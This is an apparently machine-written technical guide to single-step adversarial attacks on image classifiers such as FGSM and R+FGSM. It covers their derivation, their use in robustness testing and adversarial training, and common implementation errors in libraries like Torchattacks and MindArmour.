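# R+FGSM and other single-step adversarial attacks: how to compute them, test defences with them and train on them

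## What single-step attacks are and where they came from

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model changes an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong. A single-step attack takes little computation because each attempt computes only one gradient of the model's loss and moves the input along it once. The best known is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from 2014. R+FGSM, from 2017, makes a small random move before the gradient step. Researchers use these attacks both to test models and to train them, and both uses have made models seem robust when they were not.

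### Classifiers, budgets and robust accuracy

A classifier takes an input x, here usually an image stored as a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each class. Training adjusts its parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is small when the model gives the correct class y a high probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. An adversarial example is an input close to x that the model misclassifies although it classifies x correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported such inputs for deep networks and left open how a network that generalises well could fail on images that look the same as ordinary ones.

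Most work on single-step attacks defines "close" by limiting how far any one pixel may move. With a budget of ε, the attacker may submit any x + δ in which no entry of δ is larger than ε in size, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. These inputs form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x, which is a box. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced FGSM, justified the limit on the grounds that an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to smaller changes. Most budgets in use are well above 1/255. Some papers give ε as a fraction of the range (8/255) and others in pixel levels (8), so comparing budgets can require converting them. Implementations also clip the result to valid pixel values, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out.

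A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters, and often creates adversarial images by attacking their own model, in the hope that those images will also fool the target.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a named attack. Some papers report the error rate instead, which is 100% minus the accuracy. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports 73.9% accuracy for a model trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) under a single-step attack with ε = 16. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), which introduced R+FGSM, reports an error rate of 26.6% for the same model under the same kind of attack, on 10,000 random test images. That is 73.4% accuracy, so the two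 results agree closely. Both are top-1 figures. Top-5 figures count an answer as right if the correct class is among the model's five best guesses, so they look far better for the defender. The same model's top-5 error was 9.0%.

### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y). It has one entry per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. Suppose the loss is linear everywhere inside the box. Then

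L(θ, x + δ, y) = L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each pixel contributes its own term, and the limit on one pixel does not depend on the others, so the attacker can choose every δᵢ separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the sign of gᵢ and the full size ε, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation is therefore ε · sign(g), and the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or ε‖g‖₁. This gives the attack:

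x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sum explains why tiny changes can do so much damage. If the entries of g have an average size of m, the loss rises by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels n even though no pixel changes by more than ε. A random pattern of +ε and −ε has almost no effect, because its terms are as often negative as positive and cancel on average. Training on random noise also gives little protection against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with random ±ε noise added to the images. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

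For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation exactly. With classes y = +1 and y = −1 and a score wᵀx + b, the loss depends on the input only through the margin y(wᵀx + b). FGSM lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, which is the most any perturbation can lower it when each input coordinate changes by at most ε. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM to a logistic regression model that tells 3s from 7s, the model's error rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 (on pixels scaled from 0 to 1).

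Deep networks have no such guarantee. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are close enough to linear anyway, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. Their evidence was the high error rates that FGSM caused. Those error rates show that the gradient's direction is harmful, but not that the box contains no worse point, which is what a tester needs to know.

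The ImageNet results of Kurakin and colleagues suggest that there are worse points than the ones a single step finds. They attacked an undefended network with Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that moves towards the class the model finds least likely. The network kept 27.2% accuracy at ε = 8 and 29.5% at ε = 16. Accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation cannot rise with the budget, because the larger box contains the smaller one, so the single step at ε = 16 missed errors that it had found at ε = 8. An attack that took many small steps towards the same kind of target reduced accuracy to 1.8% at ε = 8 and 0.7% at ε = 16.

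*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the paper counted the linear pieces that a straight line from an image passes through. The line in the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than lines in random directions, and an image and its FGSM example lay on different pieces. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That seems right for exact linearity, but the count doesn't measure how much the slope changes between pieces, so a loss with many pieces can still be nearly straight. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) found that at small ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to land close to what a much stronger attack finds.

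How close the loss is to linear depends on the perturbation budget and on how the model was trained. Nearly all the problems with single-step attacks, in testing or in training, arise because the loss is not linear within the box of allowed perturbations.

### Iterative attacks and what they cost

The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the basic iterative method (BIM). It starts at x₀ = x and repeats

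xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection: it cuts every pixel back to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. They used steps of one pixel level and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) of them, so 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. That is enough to reach the edge of the box. The loss now has to be roughly linear over a distance of α at a time, which is a much weaker demand than linearity over ε.

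Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, uses the same update but starts from a random point in the box. The tester can rerun it from other random points (called restarts) and count the attack as successful on an image if any run succeeds.

The easiest way to measure an attack's compute is to count gradient computations, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. FGSM and R+FGSM need one per image. BIM with k steps needs k, and PGD with k steps and r restarts needs k × r, so PGD-50-10 (50 steps, 10 restarts) needs 500 times as many as FGSM.

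The extra computation gives a tighter measurement of robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained a model on MNIST and attacked it at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Each figure is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation, since no attack of this kind searches the whole box.

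### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs perturbed by an attack on that same model. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as one optimisation problem:

minimise over θ the average, over the data, of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so defenders use an attack to approximate it. Using FGSM amounts to solving a linearised version of the inner problem. PGD gives a better approximation.

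Each training step first runs the attack and then updates θ with the gradient of the loss at the perturbed input. By Danskin's theorem, a gradient taken at a true inner maximum points in a useful direction for the outer problem. The theorem's conditions don't hold here, because common networks have kinks where the loss is not differentiable and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues justify the method empirically, on the grounds that the adversarial loss fell consistently during their training runs.

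The choice of attack determines how much computation training takes. Training on PGD with seven steps takes eight gradient computations per batch, seven for the attack and one for the weights, while training on a single-step attack takes two. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, timed both on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. A pass through the training data took 105 seconds with PGD and 25 seconds with a single step, close to the expected factor of four.

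Tramèr and colleagues pointed out a problem with this formulation, which is that the defender adjusts the same network whose gradient the attack uses. Training can therefore lower the loss on FGSM examples either by making the model robust or by bending the loss surface around the data so that FGSM no longer finds adversarial inputs that still exist. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking, in which the local gradient is a poor guide for the attack.

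### From 2014 to 2026

The 2013 work on adversarial examples found them with an optimisation procedure too slow to run inside a training loop. FGSM was fast enough, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train on an equal mix of clean and FGSM examples, which cut a digit classifier's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two years later Kurakin and colleagues took single-step training to ImageNet, using 50 machines and Step-LL. At ε = 16, their model's accuracy was 73.9% against single-step examples but 1.5% against iterative ones. They reported this gap but thought the model might still withstand black-box attacks, because iterative examples transferred poorly between models. In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues showed that single-step examples from other models could fool models trained this way, and that adding a random step before the gradient step exposed much of the white-box weakness using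 only one gradient computation. At about the same time Mądry and colleagues showed that training on PGD examples made large enough networks resistant to iterative attacks and that FGSM training at large ε gave no such resistance, so for some years single-step training seemed unlikely to work.

Wong and colleagues revived single-step training in 2020. They started FGSM from a uniformly random point in the box of allowed perturbations and reached 45% accuracy against PGD-50-10 on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255, after six minutes of training. Earlier work had needed days, but PGD training with the same engineering speed-ups took about 17 minutes, so the attack accounts for only part of the much-quoted gain. They also coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for the way such training fails. Their summary of earlier work places BIM after R+FGSM, but BIM appeared in 2016 and R+FGSM in 2017.

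Much of the research since then concerns that failure. *SORA* (2026) describes robustness to PGD dropping to 0% within a few epochs while robustness to FGSM rises, and groups the proposed fixes into families such as added noise and adaptive step sizes. Researchers still seem to disagree about the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the failure to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that a model has learned to respond to. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) gives a different explanation in its title.

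### Names that look alike

Three different attacks go by very similar names.

| Names in use | What the attack does | Where the randomness enters |
|---|---|---|
| R+FGSM, R-FGSM, RFGSM, RAND-FGSM | Random sign step of size α, then one gradient sign step of size ε − α | Before the gradient; every pixel moves by exactly α |
| FGSM-RS, RS-FGSM, FFGSM, "Fast" FGSM | Uniform random start in the box, one gradient sign step of size α, then clipping | Before the gradient; each pixel moves by anything up to ε |
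| rFGSMᵏ | k gradient sign steps on binary features, then random rounding | After the last gradient |

The first row is the attack of Tramèr and colleagues. It appears as R-FGSM in Kariyappa and Qureshi's *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) and as RAND-FGSM in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). The second row is the attack that Wong and colleagues train on, which appears as FFGSM in the software library *Torchattacks* (2020).

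Mixing up R+FGSM and FGSM-RS can cause errors because α means different things in them. In R+FGSM, α is the size of the random step and must be smaller than ε. In FGSM-RS, it is the size of the gradient step, and the usage example in Torchattacks sets it to 10/255 with ε = 8/255. Using those values in the R+FGSM formula would give a gradient step of −2/255, which moves the input towards a lower loss.

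The third attack comes from malware detection. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) represents a program as a list of zeros and ones that record which features it has. Its rFGSMᵏ attack treats these as numbers between 0 and 1, takes k gradient sign steps, and then turns each value back into a bit by comparing it with a random threshold, so that a value of 0.7 becomes a 1 with probability 0.7. The attack may add features to the program but never removes any, which is meant to keep the malware working. The "r" stands for randomised rounding, and the deterministic version, which uses a fixed threshold, is called dFGSMᵏ. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) uses rFGSM in the same sense and found that random and fixed rounding evaded detection about equally well. Results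 for rFGSM in malware papers don't apply to R+FGSM, because rFGSM is random only in its rounding and normally takes several steps.

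## How to compute R+FGSM

R+FGSM divides the perturbation budget between a random step, which gets it away from the clean input, and a gradient step. Tramèr and colleagues define it, for a random step α smaller than ε, as

x′ = x + α · sign(z), with z drawn from a standard normal distribution

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)), with the gradient taken with respect to x′

Only the signs of z matter, so drawing z from a normal distribution just picks +1 or −1 with equal probability for each entry of the image. Later papers that use the attack, such as *'What's in the box?!'* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2021), give the same formula, but software libraries are less consistent.

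### The procedure

For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack looks like this:

```
r_fgsm(model, x, y, eps, alpha):
    check that 0 < alpha < eps
    switch the model to evaluation mode
    r     = +1 or -1 at random, for every entry of x
    x1    = clip(x + alpha * r, 0, 1)
    g     = gradient of loss(model(x1), y) with respect to x1
    x_adv = clip(x1 + (eps - alpha) * sign(g), 0, 1)
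    return x_adv
```

R+Step-LL needs two changes: y becomes the least likely class, and the last step subtracts the gradient sign instead of adding it.

The random vector r needs its own sign for every colour value of every pixel of every image. If the code draws only one sign per image, the random step just makes the whole picture slightly brighter or darker. The loss can be a sum or an average over the batch, because the sign function discards the scale of the gradient. Where the gradient is exactly zero, most software returns a sign of 0, and the colour value keeps its random shift of ±α.

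The pseudocode clips twice, like Tramèr and colleagues' published code. Some implementations clip only at the end, which gives a different result for pixels that start out black or white. For example, suppose a black pixel takes a random step down and then a gradient step up, with the published defaults of ε = 0.3 and α = 0.05. With two clips, the pixel goes from 0 to 0 to 0.25. With one clip, it goes from 0 to −0.05 to 0.20, and the code computes the gradient on an image with negative brightness. This affects many pixels on MNIST, because Tramèr and colleagues found that over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1. Neither version can exceed the budget ε, since the original pixel is in the valid range and clipping only moves the perturbed pixel closer to it.

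### Where each pixel ends up

Write r for the random sign of a pixel and s for the sign of its gradient at x′. Before clipping, the total change to the pixel is

δ = α·r + (ε − α)·s

If the two signs agree, the pixel changes by +ε or −ε, which puts it on the edge of the box. If they differ, it changes by (2α − ε) times the sign of r. No pixel can move by more than ε, so the attack needs no projection back into the box.

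With α = ε/2, a pixel returns to its original value if its random step and gradient step have different signs. About half the pixels therefore stay the same, and the rest move by the full ε in the direction of the gradient. With a smaller α, all pixels move in the direction of the gradient, but those whose signs differ move by less than ε. For example, at ε = 0.3 and α = 0.05, pixels move by 0.3 if the signs match and by 0.2 if they differ. With α above ε/2, the pixels whose signs differ move against the gradient overall.

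If the loss is exactly linear inside the box, with gradient g, FGSM raises it by ε‖g‖₁. The random step of R+FGSM adds nothing on average, and the gradient step adds (ε − α)‖g‖₁, so the expected gain is (ε − α)/ε of FGSM's. This fraction is one half at α = ε/2 and five sixths at the defaults of the published code.

A random step that happens to raise the loss adds little to the attack. For a linear loss with gradient g, the change from the random step has standard deviation α‖g‖₂. If all n entries of g are about the same size and α = ε/2, this standard deviation is 1/√n of the attack's expected gain in loss, or about 3.6% for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

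R+FGSM should therefore be weaker than FGSM when the loss is close to linear, and it can be stronger only if the loss is curved. Tramèr and colleagues found that the random step strengthened the single-step attack on every ImageNet model they tried, including the undefended ones. They took this as a sign that loss functions are generally less smooth near data points than elsewhere.

### A one-dimensional example

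One pixel is enough to show how the random step can help. Let ε = 1 and α = 0.5, and let the loss depend on the perturbation δ as

L(δ) = 1 + δ − 0.6·tanh(5δ)

The tanh term changes quickly near zero and is almost constant elsewhere, so the loss falls as δ increases in a narrow region around the clean input and rises with a slope close to 1 over most of the box. The slope is 1 − 3/cosh²(5δ), which is −2 at δ = 0 and turns positive once |δ| exceeds about 0.23.

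FGSM computes the gradient at 0, gets −2, and moves to δ = −1. The loss drops from 1 to about 0.6, so the attack has made the input easier to classify. The loss is highest at the opposite end of the box, δ = +1, where it is about 1.4.

R+FGSM starts from +0.5 or −0.5, and the slope is about +0.92 at both. The gradient step then adds 0.5, so the attack ends at +1, with a loss of about 1.4, if it started from +0.5, and at 0, with a loss of 1, if it started from −0.5. The average loss is 1.2, twice what FGSM reaches with the same number of gradient computations.

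With one pixel, half the draws gain nothing, but over many pixels the effects of the draws average out. If the loss were the mean of 784 such functions, one for each pixel, FGSM would lower it to 0.6, and R+FGSM would raise it to about 1.2 in almost every draw. Real networks combine pixels in more complicated ways, so this example shows only that the gain need not depend on a lucky draw.

The example resembles what Tramèr and colleagues saw in an ImageNet model that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on Step-LL examples. They plotted its loss in two directions around an image: the sign of the model's own gradient, and the sign of another network's gradient, adjusted to be perpendicular to the first. The loss curved sharply close to the image, and the gradient there poorly predicted the loss in the rest of the plot. The model's average gradient norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the same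 architecture without adversarial training, so its loss wasn't simply flat near the data. The one-variable function also has a steeper slope at the clean input than elsewhere, and that slope points the wrong way.

### Choosing α

R+FGSM becomes FGSM as α approaches 0, because the random step vanishes. As α approaches ε, the gradient step vanishes and leaves only random ±ε noise, which does little harm to most models. For values between 0 and ε, a larger α makes the random step more likely to escape the region where the gradient is misleading, but leaves less of the budget for a step along the better gradient outside it.

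The same one-dimensional loss shows the trade-off:

| α | Ends at (random sign + / −) | Loss (+ / −) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (FGSM) | −1 / −1 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 / −1 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | +1 / +0.4 | 1.40 / 0.82 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | +1 / 0 | 1.40 / 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.75 | +1 / −0.5 | 1.40 / 1.09 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | +1 / −0.8 | 1.40 / 0.80 | 1.10 |

At α = 0.1, the attack is still inside the misleading region when it computes the gradient, so it fails almost as badly as FGSM. Any α above 0.23 moves it out of that region, but the best value in that range depends on details of the function that nobody would know for a real network.

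Tramèr and colleagues used α = ε/2 with ε = 16/256 for ImageNet, while their MNIST code defaults to α = ε/6. A tester with no reason to prefer one value can run the attack with two or three, such as ε/6 and ε/2, and count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. A report of the result should give both α and ε, because R+FGSM with a very small α is close to FGSM and can fail for the same reason.

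FGSM-RS avoids part of this trade-off by taking a longer gradient step and clipping the result to the budget.

### Implementation errors and how to catch them

Most mistakes in implementing R+FGSM produce no error message, and the code still returns slightly noisy images and a plausible accuracy. The one-dimensional loss makes a good test because different mistakes lead to different end points. The test can use x = 0, ε = 1 and α = 0.5, with a valid range wide enough (say, −2 to 2) that clipping can't hide a mistake. Running the attack several times should show both random signs.

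| What the code does | End points | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| R+FGSM as defined | +1 or 0 | 1.40 or 1.00 |
| Leaves out the random step and uses all of ε (FGSM) | −1 | 0.60 |
| Takes the gradient at the clean input | 0 or −1 | 1.00 or 0.60 |
| Uses ε for the gradient step instead of ε − α | +1.5 or +0.5 | 1.90 or 0.91 |
| Takes two gradient steps of ε − α, clipped to the budget | +1 or −0.5 | 1.40 or 1.09 |

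**Taking the gradient at the clean input** defeats the purpose of the attack, and at least one library makes this mistake. MindArmour, a security library for Huawei's machine-learning framework MindSpore, has a class called RandomFastGradientSignMethod that cites the paper by Tramèr and colleagues. In MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.gradient_method* (2019), the method that generates the examples computes the gradient at the original input, multiplies its sign by ε − α, and then adds random signs of size α. The result is FGSM with a smaller step plus noise, which never raises the loss in the one-dimensional example.

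The mistake is hard to notice on an ordinary model. The perturbation stays within the budget, and its entries take the same possible values as in the real attack. If the loss is linear, the expected increase in loss is also the same, because the gradient is the same everywhere. The two versions give different results when the gradient at the clean input is misleading, which is the situation R+FGSM is meant for. A tester who used this class on a model with gradient masking could conclude that the random step makes no difference and that the model is robust.

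Taking a gradient step of ε after a random step of α exceeds the budget, because a pixel can then move by ε + α, or 1.5ε at α = ε/2. This makes the model look weaker than it is. Checking that the largest absolute difference between x_adv and x is at most ε, with a small tolerance for rounding, catches the error. A histogram of the differences shows more. At α = ε/2, it should contain only −ε, 0 and +ε, with about half the entries at 0, except for pixels that were clipped or had a zero gradient. A continuous spread suggests that the code uses a uniform random start, as FGSM-RS does.

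Code can also exceed the budget by mixing two norms. MindArmour has a related class, RandomFastGradientMethod, that by default scales the gradient by its ℓ2 norm (the ordinary Euclidean length) but still adds a random step of α to every pixel. With the default α = 0.035, that random step has a Euclidean length of 0.035 × √784 = 0.98 on a 28 × 28 image before clipping. If the default ε of 0.07 is read as a limit on Euclidean length, the perturbation would be about fourteen times too long, and nearly all of it would be noise.

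ε and the images must use the same pixel scale. If ε = 8/255 but pixel values run from 0 to 255, the attack changes each pixel by at most 0.03 of a level, which disappears when the image is rounded to 8 bits, so almost any model will look robust. If ε = 8 but pixel values run from 0 to 1, clipping turns nearly every changed pixel fully black or white, and almost any model will look broken. PyTorch's FGSM tutorial states that ε should not exceed 1 for data between 0 and 1, a rule that catches the second mistake.

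Normalisation causes a less obvious version of the problem. Many models expect inputs that have had the mean subtracted and been divided by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25 and the attack works on the normalised values, a step of 8/255 changes the original image by 2/255, and clipping to the range 0 to 1 raises every value below the mean to the mean. The *Torchattacks* paper recommends making normalisation the model's first layer, so that the attack works on ordinary pixel values. MindArmour multiplies ε by the width of the data range, so a user with images from 0 to 255 should pass those bounds and ε = 8/255, not 8.

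If the model is left in training mode, dropout switches off random parts of it, so the attack computes its gradient on a different network from the one under test. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, uses the statistics of the current batch in this mode, so the gradient for one image depends on the other images in the batch. It usually also updates its stored averages, so the attack can change the model it is meant to test.

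The code of Tramèr and colleagues turns training mode off both when computing test attacks and when measuring the error. An older version of MindArmour (MindSpore, 2019) calls `set_train()` on the network it uses for gradients, which turns training mode on. The version with the clean-input gradient no longer contains that call.

In a PyTorch training loop, the attack can also leave unwanted gradients on the weights. The usual call to `backward()` computes gradients for the weights as well as the input and adds them to any already stored. Unless the loop clears them after the attack, they become part of the next weight update.

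### Libraries that take several steps

The RFGSM class in Torchattacks runs a multi-step attack by default. In the *Torchattacks* paper, the attack takes a random step of size α, then repeats a gradient sign step of size ε − α, clipping the result to the budget each time. The paper's example call uses ε = 8/255, α = 4/255 and `steps=2`. The current Torchattacks documentation lists defaults of ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and `steps=10`, so the default attack computes ten gradients per image.

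By the paper's formula, this call gives R+FGSM with α = ε/2:

```
torchattacks.RFGSM(model, eps=8/255, alpha=4/255, steps=1)
```

The documentation describes α as the "step size", which is correct for the library's BIM and PGD classes. In the formula for RFGSM, α is the size of the random step and the gradient step has size ε − α, so a user who raises α to lengthen the gradient step would shorten it.

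The ten-step version isn't equivalent to PGD with small steps either. If the current code still follows the published formula, the default gradient step is 6/255, and no pixel can move more than 8/255 from its original value. Apart from clipping at black and white, each pixel can then end up only 2, 4 or 8 levels above or below the original. This search is coarse compared with ten steps of 2/255.

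Extra steps usually make an attack stronger, so running RFGSM for more than one step by mistake matters most when someone compares FGSM with R+FGSM to measure the effect of the random step. If RFGSM ran for ten steps, the difference could come from the extra gradients. When a paper reports "RFGSM" results from Torchattacks without giving the number of steps, readers can't rule this out.

Villalba (2020), *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.rand_fgsm_attack*, is a short implementation that follows the definition and is part of a toolkit from Johns Hopkins University. It runs only if α is smaller than ε, computes one gradient at the shifted input, and takes a step of ε − α. MindArmour also accepts α = ε, which leaves only noise. Villalba's code clips only once, at the end, so its results can differ from those of Tramèr and colleagues' code on images with many black or white pixels.

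## Choosing the loss, the target class, the norm and the number of restarts

FGSM and R+FGSM, as defined so far, use the true label, the cross-entropy loss, a limit on the change to each pixel and one attempt per image. A tester can change any of these and still compute only one gradient per attempt. Some changes shift the measured accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, and others by more than twenty points.

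### The target class and label leaking

FGSM raises the loss for the true class without aiming at any particular wrong class. A targeted step lowers the loss for a class the attacker has picked. Kurakin and colleagues define Step-LL as

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL)), where y_LL is the class with the lowest probability p(y | x)

The formula doesn't contain the true label, and this turned out to matter. Kurakin and colleagues trained one ImageNet model on FGSM examples and another on Step-LL examples, then tested each with the attack used in its training:

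| Attack in training and test | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |

The FGSM-trained model did better on attacked images than on clean ones. At ε = 8, the attack must have corrected the model's predictions on at least 12.1% of all images, more than half of the 23.4% that the model got wrong without it. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. They attribute it to FGSM changing the image in a simple, predictable way that depends on the true label, so a model can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. The effect vanished when they used iterative attacks or attacks that ignore the true label. They therefore advise against testing with FGSM on true labels and recommend using the model's predicted class instead.

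Using predicted labels is a weaker remedy than it looks. When the model classifies an image correctly, the predicted class is the true class, so both versions of FGSM produce the same perturbation. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) reports an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 model with 92.89% accuracy on clean images, 96.94% under FGSM and 0% under 20-step PGD. Only 7.11% of the images were misclassified before the attack, so at least 89.83% were classified correctly both before and after it. FGSM with predicted labels would leave all of these correct, so the model would still score almost 90% despite having no robustness.

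*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also disputes the explanation. It reports label leaking even when the attack didn't use true labels, and attributes it to a gradient step that lowers the loss at small ε. By this explanation, label leaking is a result of gradient masking, and changing the label can't prevent it. In any case, a tester should count an image as an error if the model misclassifies the clean version, because leaving the image unchanged is an allowed perturbation. This ensures that robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

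Predicted labels also worked badly for training on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues trained a model this way, and it had 40.0% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16, compared with 36.7% for an undefended model and 72.2% for one trained on Step-LL. They recommend Step-LL or a random target class for training.

One drawback of testing with Step-LL is that the least likely class is usually the hardest to reach. Sriramanan and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of PGD against one of their own CIFAR-10 models, which had 80.49% clean accuracy. Accuracy fell to 79.50% when the attack targeted the least likely class, 74.37% with a random target and 53.04% with no target. Testing with only the least likely class would have missed nearly all the errors that the untargeted attack caused. Attacks that use targets to find more errors try several classes, usually the most likely wrong ones.

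### The loss

Write z_k for the model's score for class k before the scores become probabilities (the logit), and p_k for the probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

∇L = Σ p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y), summed over the wrong classes k

Each term pushes the image towards one wrong class, with that class's probability as its weight. If the model is very confident, all the weights are close to zero and so is the gradient. FGSM still works with a small gradient because it uses only the signs, but it fails when the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero.

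In 32-bit arithmetic, the computed p_y rounds to exactly 1 when the correct logit leads by about 17, and the part of the gradient that pushes the image away from the true class disappears. If the lead is about 100, the other probabilities also round to zero, and so does the rest of the gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 defence for which nearly every gradient entry was zero, so 100 steps of PGD had almost no effect. Dividing all the logits by a constant made the attack much stronger without changing any of the model's predictions. Counting the zeros in the gradient is a quick way to check for this.

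Code that steps along the raw gradient instead of its sign has trouble well before any gradient values round to zero. For one defence examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the size of the cross-entropy gradient varied by several orders of magnitude, while that of a margin loss usually varied by no more than one order of magnitude.

A margin loss compares the true class only with its strongest rival:

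M = max over k ≠ y of z_k − z_y

The margin loss, max_{j≠y} z_j − z_y, is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image. Its gradient is ∇z_j − ∇z_y, where j is the most likely wrong class, and it doesn't shrink just because the model is confident. With only two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is the same gradient multiplied by a positive number, so FGSM gives the same result with either loss, barring rounding errors.

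With three or more classes, the gradients of the cross-entropy and margin losses can point in different directions. Suppose an image has two pixels and the model gives probabilities of 0.90 to the true class y, 0.06 to class B and 0.04 to class C. Let ∇z_B − ∇z_y = (3, −1) and ∇z_C − ∇z_y = (−1, 3). The cross-entropy gradient is 0.06·(3, −1) + 0.04·(−1, 3) = (0.14, 0.06), so FGSM raises both pixels, which increases z_B − z_y and z_C − z_y by 2ε each if the logits are linear. The margin loss uses only B, the most likely wrong class, so its step raises the first pixel and lowers the second, which increases z_B − z_y by 4ε. Since z_y starts ln(0.90/0.06) = 2.71 above z_B, the margin step succeeds at ε = 0.68, while the cross-entropy step needs ε = 1.36.

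The margin loss isn't always better, because the most likely wrong class may not be the easiest to reach. If the logits are linear, the budget needed to reach class k is

(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇(z_y − z_k)‖₁

and a class with a lower score but a steeper gradient can need less. Checking several classes costs one extra gradient for each.

Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models meant to be robust to ℓ∞ attacks. With the PGD version that most often gave the lowest accuracy, accuracy averaged 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. They also proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits so that rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss. DLR averaged 50.47%, about the same as the margin loss, but was more reliable. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never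 more than 5% better. AutoAttack uses cross-entropy in one of its attacks and a targeted form of DLR in another.

The guided margin attack of Sriramanan and colleagues adds a term for how far the model's output has moved. With f(x) for the vector of class probabilities and x̃ for the current perturbed image, it maximises

max over k ≠ y of f_k(x̃) − f_y(x̃) + λ‖f(x̃) − f(x)‖₂²

The gradient of the added term is 2λ Σ (f_k(x̃) − f_k(x)) ∇f_k(x̃), summed over all classes. It pushes towards classes whose probability has already risen and away from those whose probability has fallen, most strongly where the change is largest. Every difference is zero at the clean image, so the term can change a single step only after a random start.

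The term's formula uses the clean image for comparison, but the published pseudocode for the multi-step attack uses the noisy starting image. Using the noisy image makes the term's gradient zero at the first step, so a single-step version written that way would be an ordinary margin attack.

Sriramanan and colleagues measured the gain on a CIFAR-10 model from TRADES, a multi-step adversarial training method, with ε = 0.031. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

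| Loss | 10 steps | 100 steps | 100 steps, 5 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 56.70% | 55.61% | 55.27% |
| Margin on logits | 55.04% | 54.19% | 54.07% |
| Margin on probabilities | 54.87% | 53.94% | 53.80% |
| Guided margin | 54.95% | 53.29% | 53.17% |

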